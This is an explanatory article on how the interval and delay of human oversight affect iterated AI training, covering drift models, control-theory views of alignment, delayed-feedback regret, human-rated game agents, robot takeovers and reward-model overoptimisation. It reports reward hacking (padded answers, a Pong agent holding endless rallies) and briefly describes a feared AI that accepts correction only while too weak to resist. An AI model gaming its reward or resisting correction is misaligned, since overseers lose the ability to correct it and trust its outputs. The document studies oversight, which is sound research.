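# How the frequency and delay of human oversight affect iterated AI training

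## Drift, correction and delay in a training loop

In iterated training, developers train an AI system in repeated rounds, each starting from the model, data or feedback that earlier rounds produced. Developers of chatbots, game-playing programs and robots use it. In each round, the model produces outputs (such as answers to questions), a judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

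The judge can be a person. People are slow and expensive, though, so developers commonly collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model to predict them. This second model, the reward model, then does most of the scoring. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) gives an idea of the saving. By fine-tuning reward models on an expert's written feedback over several rounds, the researchers closed all or nearly all of a performance gap while using the expert's time up to 20 times more efficiently. (The "expert" was itself a language model standing in for a human.)

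A reward model only approximates the judgments of the people it imitates, and training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it is good. If the reward model rates long answers too highly, the model in training will learn to pad. Earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring is called reward hacking. Overoptimisation is training past the point where real quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. These problems arise partly because the reward model becomes stale. It learned from the outputs of an earlier version of the model in training, and after enough rounds the current version writes things that no human judge has seen. This is why researchers are interested in on-policy data, which is training data produced by the current version (a "policy" is a model's way of choosing outputs).

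Drift is the cumulative movement of a model's behaviour away from what its overseers intend over rounds of training. A correction is a change that overseers make to the model, its reward or its training data to undo drift. The strength of a correction is the fraction of the measured drift that it removes.

Oversight interval and oversight latency are easy to confuse. The interval is how much training passes between one human judgement that feeds back into the loop and the next. The latency is the delay between a behaviour appearing and a correction for it taking effect. When someone adjusts a shower, the interval is the time between checks of the water temperature, and the latency includes the time hot water takes to travel along the pipe after they turn the tap. A person who keeps a hand under the water has almost no interval, but in an old building may still have a latency of half a minute.

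### Two illustrative models

The two simple models below use invented numbers to show how interval, latency and strength trade off. Both treat drift as a single quantity, e, which is zero when the AI behaves as intended.

In Model A every round adds the same amount of drift, d. Every round the overseers also remove a fraction k of the drift, but they work from a measurement that is t rounds old:

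e(n+1) = e(n) + d − k·e(n−t)

The drift can settle only at e = d/k, where each round removes exactly what it adds (k·e = d). It settles if and only if k is above 0 and below 2cos(tπ/(2t+1)), a standard result on delayed equations. Matsunaga (1999), in *The Asymptotic Stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits this result to Levin and May, who published in a population-biology journal in 1976, and to Kuruklis in 1994.

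| Delay in rounds (t) | Correction strength k must stay below | Settled drift must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5d |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0d |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.6d |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.2d |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6.7d |

The shower example shows why corrections must be small when the delay is long. A bather who turns the tap a long way whenever the water feels cold keeps turning it while the hot water is still in the pipe, gets scalded, and then turns it just as far back. Model A behaves the same way. With d = 1, k = 0.5 and no delay, the drift rises from zero to 2 and stays there. With a delay of three rounds, it climbs to 4.5 by round 5 and falls to −1 by round 12. Negative drift means that the overseers have overcorrected and made, for instance, a flattering chatbot curt. The swings keep widening, with the drift reaching about 5.6 by round 19 and about −2.2 by round 26.

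Cutting k to 0.2 restores stability. The drift overshoots to about 6 and then settles at 5, 2.5 times the level in the undelayed loop. When measurements arrive late, corrections in Model A must be weaker to keep the loop stable, which leaves more drift. For long delays the limit on k is close to π/(2t+1), so the lowest drift that overseers can maintain grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a number between 0 and 1. Verification effort T raises it, and a drift pressure p, which grows with the part of the work that is hard to measure, lowers it. Alignment settles at T/(T+p), which is one half when effort equals the drift pressure and three quarters when effort is three times the pressure. With no effort, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. The equation contains no delay, so more verification always helps. In Model A, a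 stronger correction can make a steady loop oscillate when measurements arrive late.

Drift can also cause more drift. A chatbot that flatters its users may get more approval, and training on that approval would produce more flattery. Each round of Model B multiplies the drift by a, and the overseers remove a fraction k of it every N rounds. Each cycle of N rounds therefore multiplies the drift by a^N(1−k), and the drift stays bounded only if that product is below 1.

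If drift grows by 10% a round (a = 1.1) and each correction removes half of it (k = 0.5), drift stays bounded only when N, the number of rounds between corrections, is at most 7. At N = 7 each cycle shrinks the drift by about 3%, and at N = 8 each cycle enlarges it by about 7%, without limit. Model A has no such threshold when its corrections come on time every N rounds. Its highest drift between corrections is N·d/k, so doubling the interval doubles that drift.

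Delay further shortens the allowable gap between corrections in Model B. Suppose the measurement is three rounds old when the correction is applied. The overseers remove half of the measured drift, but the drift has since grown by a factor of 1.1³, or 1.33. The condition becomes a^N(1 − k/a³) < 1, so N can be at most 4. (The formula assumes that each measurement comes after the previous correction, so N must be at least 3.) If the overseers remove all the drift they measured (k = 1), a quarter of the current drift remains, and they must correct again within 14 rounds. With a fresh measurement, the same correction would eliminate the drift. If drift doubles every round, corrections that remove half cannot shrink it at any frequency.

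### Wiener on the speed of machines

The worry that people may act too slowly to control machines predates modern machine learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned that because human action is slow, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall. Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may understand it only long after the machine has finished, when criticism is useless.

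Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nothing in the factory is broken and the owner can switch it off, so the loss comes entirely from the delay in finding out. Wiener also compared a machine's operator, who can act but may lack timely information, to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because they get no feedback about where their limbs are.

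Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. He may be right about intentions, but this doesn't refute the argument about speed, because the bottle factory has no will of its own and does exactly what its programmer specified.

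Wiener advised that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, people should be quite sure in advance that the purpose put into it is the one they really want. Later writers have looked for a way around this demanding standard.

### Alignment as a feedback-control problem

One such attempt concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself or builds its successor. In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much thinking about RSI implicitly assumes Wiener's predicament and supposes that developers must load exactly the right values at the start, then hope that those values persist. Millidge compares this to sending a rocket to Mars by choosing the perfect launch angle. Small errors grow along the way, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft measure their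 deviation and fire thrusters to correct it, so the launch only has to be roughly right.

In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such steering, a control system needs sensors, actuators and a target. Sensors measure how far the model has strayed from the target. They include behavioural tests, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings. Actuators move the model back, mainly through further training, though developers can also intervene directly on its internal activity. With these parts, the controller can be much simpler than the system it controls, as a thermostat is simpler than the weather it compensates for. It also doesn't need an exact theory of the system, provided the system starts near the target and the controller keeps it there.

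Millidge acknowledges that delay is the weak point. A long enough lag between disturbance and response can make a controllable system uncontrollable, as happens in Model A when k is above its limit. Engineers reduce the problem by reacting to the error's rate of change as well as its size, which amounts to anticipating. For AI training, Millidge proposes that developers pause after each round to test the model and correct it if necessary before starting the next, which rocket engineers cannot do during a flight.

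Pausing training until the reviewers have finished is a strong remedy in the two models, because both measure delay in rounds rather than calendar time. The pause turns a three-round delay into no delay, whether the reviewers need a day or a month. Where a pause is impossible, Millidge expects that rounds lasting weeks or months would still leave time for people in the loop. A pause does not help users whom a drifted model has already reached, and it slows the developer down.

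The argument assumes that overseers can measure drift and that their corrections push in the right direction. Readers who commented on the essay mostly questioned the first assumption. One pointed out that AI developers have only a vague idea of the target and no reliable way to detect how close a model is to it. If they had such a method, the reader argued, they would hardly need control theory, since they could train the model directly on the measured distance. Training on an imperfect measure would run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

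The objection has support from people who work on training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, start from the premise that neither human annotators nor automated rewards faithfully capture the feedback developers would like to give. They accept this and tell the model how trustworthy the feedback is for each sample. Researchers have also proposed drift gauges, such as the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (2026), though that paper leaves open how well the index works against a system that tries to defeat it.

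How much a bad measurement hurts depends on the kind of error. Suppose a judge has a steady bias and always overlooks a fixed amount c of flattery. Model A then settles at d/k + c, and faster or more frequent judgements from the same judge do not reduce c. Suppose instead that the judge sees only half of the drift. In Model B, with growth of 10% a round, corrections meant to remove half the drift now remove a quarter, and the longest safe interval between corrections drops from 7 rounds to 3. More frequent oversight can make up for this second kind of error.

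On direction, Millidge requires only that a dial marked "go left" move the system left, by whatever amount. Evidence from a related task suggests that even this is not guaranteed. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) had language models revise texts against requirements that a program could check, and gave them complete and correct feedback on every error. The models still differed widely in whether they fixed the errors, and the same intervention could help one model out of a recurring mistake and hinder another. The paper concludes that exact feedback gives "observability, not control", since a model can receive an exact account of its errors and still fail to fix them. The models were revising texts rather than having their weights updated, so the result bears on training only by analogy.

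Matsunaga's main theorem covers corrections that are only roughly right. It deals with drift in two dimensions, where the correction points away from the true direction by an angle θ. In training, this might be a change aimed at flattery that also shifts some other trait. With a delay of t rounds, the limit on correction strength is 2cos((tπ+θ)/(2t+1)). At 45 degrees off, the limits for delays of one, two and three rounds are about 0.52, 0.31 and 0.22, roughly half the limits of 1, 0.62 and 0.45 for a perfectly aimed correction. At 90 degrees the limit is zero whatever the delay, so no strength of correction works. Millidge's modest requirement is therefore enough in principle for any angle short of 90 degrees, but larger angles and longer delays both require gentler corrections, and their effects combine.

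Other readers doubted that control theory fits at all. One wrote that it usually deals with smooth quantities, while self-improvement makes finite jumps and may cross capability thresholds where past trends mislead. Another said that pessimists about RSI fear that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only because it is too weak to resist, a concern that does not rely on growing deviations. In Model B, k would then shrink as the system grows more capable, so an interval that was safe in early rounds would become unsafe later. The only obvious remedy within feedback control is to correct early, while k is still high.

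### What delay costs a learner

Models A and B treat the drift as given, but in a training loop it partly depends on the judge, because the model adapts to whatever the judge rewards. A branch of learning theory has studied how much delay adds to a learner's regret in both situations. Regret is the total reward that the best fixed choice in hindsight would have earned, minus the total that the learner earned. For example, a learner who picks one of ten advertisements each day and ends the year 300 clicks behind the best one has a regret of 300. With good algorithms, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

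The basic theorem on delay comes from *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013). Delay increases regret by an additive term in stochastic problems, where rewards come from a fixed random source, and by a multiplicative factor in adversarial problems, where rewards may change in any way.

The method for the adversarial case runs several copies of an ordinary learner, and each copy waits for its own feedback before it acts again. With a constant delay of τ rounds, this takes τ + 1 copies, and each learns from only 1/(τ+1) of the rounds. If the ordinary learner's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), the copies together have regret of at most (τ+1)·f(n/(τ+1)). When f grows as the square root of n, as is common, a delay of three rounds doubles the bound. In the stochastic case, old feedback is as useful as new feedback because the source does not change.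 The learner can store results in a queue and use them in any order, and its only extra loss comes from the poor choices it makes while waiting. That loss is at most proportional to the longest delay, however many rounds follow.

Joulani and colleagues said that their proof that delay must multiply regret covered only problems where the learner sees the reward of every option after each round. The multiplied bound was too pessimistic for adversarial bandit problems, where the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) showed that the best achievable regret with K options, delay d and T rounds is of the order of √((K+d)T), compared with an earlier bound of √((d+1)KT). Ignoring constants, with ten options, a delay of nine rounds and 10,000 rounds in all, the newer formula gives about 436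 and the earlier one 1,000. With no delay, both give about 316.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) gives the current result for bandits, in which delay adds a term to the regret in both the stochastic and adversarial settings. The stochastic term stops growing, while the adversarial term keeps growing with the number of rounds. The contrast that Joulani and colleagues drew between the two settings still holds, but it is weaker.

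An overseer who maintains a reward model is a learner in this sense, choosing a scoring rule and finding out later how well it tracked human judgement. The model in training moves towards whatever the current rule overrates, which puts the overseer closer to the adversarial case, where the harm from latency keeps growing. If the model stayed fixed, last month's human judgements would be as useful as today's, and latency would do harm only once. This application to oversight is an inference from the theorem, not part of it, and a model in training is not a perfect adversary, since much of what the reward model scores highly is also what people want.

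Regret may also be too lenient a measure here. It compares the overseer's rules with a fixed alternative on the outputs that actually occurred, but a different rule would have led to different outputs. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made this criticism in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and proposed policy regret, which counts what would have happened if the learner had followed the alternative from the start and the adversary had responded to it. No bandit algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret approaches zero against an adversary with unlimited memory, but such guarantees exist if the adversary remembers only a bounded number of past rounds.

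Delay can do less harm when two learners adapt to each other. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of players with exactly opposed interests who receive their feedback late. When both run the paper's algorithm, each player's regret stays within a constant multiple of one plus the largest number of results outstanding at any time, however long the game lasts. Against an arbitrary opponent, the bound is weaker and grows with the square root of the number of rounds plus the total delay. Earlier work cited in the paper found that even a fixed delay of one round can destroy the constant-regret guarantee of a standard algorithm not adjusted for delay.

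*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when people try to outwit a decision rule, the outcome also depends on how quickly each side adapts. Its running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their messages to it, so its designer has to choose a rule that will still work after they do. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers adapt weekly, tailoring messages to the current filter is pointless, because a later version will judge most of them. In one standard setting (logistic regression, where spammers can change their messages but not whether they count as spam), both sides end up better off when the filter adapts faster than the spammers. A reward model that stays frozen while the model in training takes thousands of steps is like the filter left in place for months.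 The comparison is weaker for a reward model that is updated often, because the result assumes opponents who learn to anticipate the filter's reaction, whereas ordinary training simply adjusts a language model to raise the score it is given.

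## Game-playing agents and robots taught by human ratings

Researchers first studied oversight latency and oversight interval directly in small game-playing programs and simple robots that people trained by rating their behaviour. Most of the early experiments date from 2009 to 2018 and involve learners far weaker than today's, so their scores are only of historical interest. The mechanisms researchers found still matter, and they are easy to see in these tasks because most of the games had a true score that researchers could compare with the ratings.

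### Crediting a late rating to the right action

A person can train a game-playing program or a robot by pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad" while it acts. People typically press the key about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are rating. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes between 6 and 24 more decisions in that time. If the software applies the rating to the robot's latest action, it rewards or punishes an action the person wasn't rating. The regret theorems for delayed feedback don't address this problem, because they assume the learner knows which choice each late result belongs to.

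*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER program learns to predict the trainer's ratings and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. The program learns nothing when the trainer gives no rating, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

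When actions come too fast for people to rate one by one, TAMER divides each rating among recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each of them. Calculating those probabilities requires an assumption about how reaction times vary. In Mountain Car, one of the test games, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, that action gets none of the rating because it is too recent. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

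Nineteen people trained Mountain Car programs. On average, these programs did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes (complete attempts at the task), after which the conventional learner caught up. Another nine people trained programs to play Tetris, where decisions came less often than once a second, so the software did not need to divide each rating among several decisions. By the third game, these programs cleared about 66 lines per game. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game but learned nothing in their first hundred games or more.

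*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which changes the probability of an action directly instead of predicting ratings. To account for reaction time, COACH first applies each rating to the action taken a fixed six decisions (0.198 seconds) earlier. It then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of past actions whose weights fade at every step, to extend the rating to older actions. For ordinary ratings the weights fade by 5% a step, so an action taken 0.8 seconds before the key press gets about 40% of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before. For strong praise they fade by only 0.01% a step, so an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight, and a trainer can reward a whole sequence at once.

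One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. On the same robot, TAMER learned only the simpler behaviours and tended to forget them when the trainer moved on to a new one. Both methods allowed for the trainer's reaction time, so the comparison doesn't show how much that helped.

MacGlashan and colleagues also found a reason why an old rating can mislead even if the software matches it to the right action. They asked people online to train a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had scripted. Everyone rated the same step, the start of an acceptable but roundabout route, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had just watched the dog behave badly, −18.3 from those who had already seen it take the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those who had seen it take the best route.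 The trainers were rating how the dog's behaviour had changed as well as the behaviour itself. Praise for a mediocre step might therefore help a beginner but would hold the learner back if it took effect after the learner had improved.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested how much harm comes from ignoring the delay in ratings, using a simulated observer in two grid games. In Maze, the agent (the program that acts in the game) had to reach a goal in an 8-by-8 grid. In Taxi, it had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The observer rated a move as good if it brought the agent closer to its current target and bad otherwise. In the tests with delay, a rating arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. A learner that treated every rating as immediate would therefore attach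 70% of them to the wrong move.

The researchers averaged results over 30 runs. In Maze without delay, a learner that added the ratings to the game's own rewards beat an otherwise identical learner without ratings. With delay, the two performed about equally. Arakawa and colleagues also report that ignoring the delay could make the effect of feedback "totally 'negative'", meaning worse than no feedback, although their Maze results show only the loss of the benefit. Harm could arise, for example, if the agent steps away from the goal and then back towards it, because a rating that comes one step late punishes the step back.

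The paper's own method, DQN-TAMER, spreads each rating over recent moves and learns separately from ratings and from the game's rewards. It outperformed the alternatives in both games, even though it wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely when spreading the ratings. A rough guess about the delay was therefore good enough in these games.

The same experiments varied how often ratings came. Rarer ratings slowed every learner that used them and hurt Deep TAMER most, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from ratings alone. When the observer stopped giving ratings after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stagnated, but DQN-TAMER kept improving because it could also learn from the game's rewards. There is no such second signal when human judgement is the only guide to what people want.

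### Ratings throughout training or only at the start

Live rating becomes impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1% of the agent's experience and trained a reward model to judge the rest. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
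2. Software picked pairs of clips from the agent's practice, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and the agent then practised against the updated version.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If the scores in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

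P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

They also planned when to ask for comparisons. In simulated robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent. They then asked gradually less often, reaching half the starting rate after two million frames of practice. They wanted a usable reward model early, but also wanted to keep adapting it as the agent reached new situations. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in these tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made score, from 900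 comparisons made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. One variant gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program made the comparisons using the task's true score, so they contained no human error and any difference came from the timing. The researchers singled out this variant for its poor performance, but they published the results as learning curves, without a table of scores. The robotics tests used 700 comparisons and averaged five runs, while the Atari tests used about 5,500 and averaged three.

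In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the variant sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score. It kept up extremely long rallies that endlessly repeated the same sequence of shots.

The cause was a stale reward model, which had learned from the agent's early play and captured only part of the true reward. Early in training, a Pong agent constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips probably taught the reward model much more about missing than about scoring. Training the agent further couldn't fix this because nobody would compare clips of endless rallies with clips of winning shots. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback must be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

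Their runs with paid human raters may show the same problem. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons worked as well as the program's answers or slightly worse. The researchers listed the raters' uneven pace among the possible reasons for the worse results, because it can concentrate comparisons on a narrow range of situations.

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, came closer to testing frequency alone with a real person. Their reward model was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that people can read, so the researchers could see what the model had got wrong. One participant, one of the two authors, made about 600 comparisons per run in two tasks. In FoodLava, the agent had to move through a maze to a patch of food, and in LunarLander it had to land a spacecraft gently.

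| Task | Run | Episodes with feedback | Episodes after the last feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava | First | 100 | 300 |
| FoodLava | Second | 300 | 100 |
| LunarLander | First | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | Second | 190 | 10 |

In the first runs, the agent soon scored highly according to the reward model, but its true performance declined after feedback stopped. The FoodLava reward model rewarded too large an area around the food, and the agent sometimes halted just short of it. The LunarLander reward model gave high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent crashed. In the second runs, the same number of comparisons was spread over more of the training, and the decline disappeared. The area rewarded by the new FoodLava model stayed within the food patch, and the new LunarLander model penalised falling too fast.

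This is weak evidence by itself, because there was one run per setting and the participant knew how the first runs had failed before starting the second. Bewley and Lecue also ran FoodLava five times with simulated, error-free answers that stopped at the same point, episode 100. Average final performance was slightly better than when the reward model learned from a fixed set of old recordings. Stopping early is therefore not always harmful, and it may matter more when the answers come from a person.

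The same researchers found another problem with old recordings in a survey of 62 people, who compared recordings of a simulated car that had to drive around obstacles to a goal. The resulting reward model sometimes rewarded the car for facing away from the goal. In the recordings, successful cars had often turned away first to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck. Bewley and Lecue suggest that this error would have been less likely to last with feedback during training, because people could have penalised the first cars that drove the wrong way.

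### Takeovers in robot training, 2025 and 2026

Many robots now learn first from human demonstrations and then from supervised practice. When the robot makes a mistake, a person takes control, and the recorded correction becomes training data. These corrections give the robot examples from situations it gets itself into, which the demonstrations may never have covered.

When a person takes over from a robot, the takeover can serve several purposes at once. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, argue that developers should record these purposes separately. Taking control prevents harm, while the corrective action shows the robot what it should have done. People also oversee robots without taking control, by auditing outcomes to check whether an attempt succeeded and by approving changes to the system.

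Mixing up these roles can corrupt the training. Suppose an object starts slipping from a robot's gripper, and a person takes over and completes the lift. If the software credits the whole attempt with the success, it reinforces the bad grip. Luo and colleagues describe a system, TORL-VLA, that prevents this by giving the robot's actions before a takeover no credit for a success that came after it.

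Developers also disagree about whether to treat a person's corrections as good examples. According to the overview in *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system called Sirius trains the robot to copy the person's actions and treats the takeover as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. Another, RLIF, penalises whatever led to the takeover and doesn't assume that the person then acted well. *Q-OIL* (2026) provides some support for this caution. Eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to step in after progress had stalled. Their action had a higher estimated long-term value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

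Reaction time matters here too, though delays in supervising a robot often have more to do with attention and judgement than with reflexes. If a supervisor takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect of delay with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert. When trained on equal amounts of data from takeovers with low, average and high delay, the humanoid earned average rewards of 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343 respectively. The reward was therefore about a fifth lower with high delay than with low delay.

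Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of learning from human supervisors' late takeovers in a driving simulator. HG-DAgger, a standard method, only imitates the person's corrections. EIL also learns from their timing, treating the moments just before a takeover as bad and other moments as good. On a simulated highway, cars trained with HG-DAgger crashed or left the road in 85% of attempts, and those trained with EIL did so every time. Because the takeovers were late, EIL had counted mistakes made well before them as good. Treating the feedback as prompt did more harm than ignoring its timing, which matches the warning from the grid games. On the two other driving tasks, however, EIL did about as well as HG-DAgger.

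The researchers' own method asks supervisors to rate afterwards, on a four-point scale, how late they were, and then infers which earlier moments were probably at fault. It cut the highway failure rate to 34%. As with TAMER's assumed reaction times, a rough estimate of the delay recovered much of the performance lost to it.

Other developers try to shorten the delay. The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) overlays the robot's planned motion on the supervisor's view of the workspace, so the supervisor can take over before an error happens. Corrections also take time to reach the robot's controller, because many systems still save them and retrain in batches. The system in *Training in Deployment* (2026) learns while the robot works and installs an updated controller between episodes.

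Takeovers usually become rarer as training proceeds, but that alone does not show that the robot needs less oversight. In HIL-SERL, a 2025 system that combines practice with human corrections, people stepped in often at first and less as the robot improved. Part of such a decline can come from changes in how people supervise. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who have come to trust a robot may wait to see whether it recovers from a small mistake. Takeovers would then become rarer and later even if the robot made the same errors. Human takeovers can also become rarer because software does the supervising. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned agent decides when to interrupt the robot, what to do and when to hand control back, and a person remains only as a backstop.

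Luo and colleagues note that people may take over less often but spend more time on demonstrations, outcome labels, audits and approvals. Audits matter most when software checks whether an attempt succeeded, because a faulty checker may never trigger a takeover. In one simulated experiment they describe, a robot-learning system saved a faulty success checker. Of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed, 91% had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the checker.

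Incomplete records make such problems harder to notice. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that if developers leave takeovers out of the data, successes that depended on human help can make a robot look safe on its own. Luo and colleagues recommend that developers report the different kinds of human effort separately and state what triggers a takeover, who has authority to respond and how quickly that person can act.

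## Reward models refreshed between rounds of language-model training

Developers of language models rarely have people rate answers while the model is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually collect a batch of human comparisons first, then train the language model for thousands of steps against a reward model. Iterated RLHF repeats this cycle with fresh comparisons of the latest version's answers. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) says the batches are large because every update to a large language model is expensive. The reward model stays fixed between batches while the language model changes.

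### Why a fixed reward model goes wrong

A reward model that stays fixed becomes stale as training changes the model's outputs. For example, if people usually preferred the longer answer in comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. This does little harm until training produces answers longer than any that people saw. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report that they had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A stale reward model also caused the endless rallies in Pong.

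More comparisons of the starting model's answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because all the data come from that model. Retraining the reward model after every update would be ideal but takes too much computing power. The paper's method instead retrains it in stages on the old comparisons, reweighted to reflect the answers the current model tends to give. Without new data, this method reached a higher final reward than standard training. But reweighting adds no information about kinds of answers that nobody has compared, so developers still need people to judge those.

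### How far a model can move

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and falls as a language model trains against a fixed reward model. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the preferred answer was always the one with the higher gold score. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained a language model against each of them. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality and compared it with the smaller reward model's score, which the language model was trained to increase.

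They measured the language model's movement by its KL divergence from the starting model. To estimate this, researchers sample answers from the current model, calculate how many times likelier each answer is under the current model than under the starting one, and average the logarithms of those ratios. For example, a KL of 106 on answers of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) means that each token is typically about 1.7 times as likely as before. Gao and colleagues used the square root of the KL as their distance, d, and found that in reinforcement learning the true reward followed

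R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much true reward training gains at first, and β reflects how fast that gain shrinks with distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training could go further before true reward fell. The formula does not hold very close to d = 0.

The slope of R is α − β log d − β. True reward peaks where the slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1, where it equals βd. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, true reward peaks at 3.1, when d = 10.3 and the KL is about 106. It returns to zero, the starting model's level, at about d = 28. For any coefficients, it returns to zero at 2.72 times the value of d at the peak.

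Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance and each use a new reward model, the total true reward increases by β·d·log k. The table applies this result to the invented coefficients.

| Total distance d | KL | True reward, one reward model | True reward, four reward models in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
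| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| 41.2 | 1,700 | −4.8 | 12.4 |

Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first few refreshes matter most. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to fail when rounds become very short, and did not test it. They also noted that refreshing would not affect the losses captured by α. These include the loss from random error in the reward model, which makes some answers score well by luck.

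The formula is a reason to measure the safe interval between refreshes by how far the model has moved rather than by elapsed time. In these experiments, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If 1,000 steps took the model in the example to d = 5, it would reach the peak after about 2,060 steps. The reward model would be equally out of date at that point whether the developer's hardware took an afternoon or a month to run those steps. A developer could therefore track the KL since the last batch of human comparisons and collect a new batch when the KL passes a limit.

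Setting that limit is hard because developers cannot calculate α and β without knowing the true reward. KL is also an imperfect measure. Some changes raise it without affecting quality, while a small, targeted change could greatly alter behaviour and barely raise it. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so a limit that suits one method can be wrong for another.

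A common safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the KL. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no more true reward at a given KL. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. True reward peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

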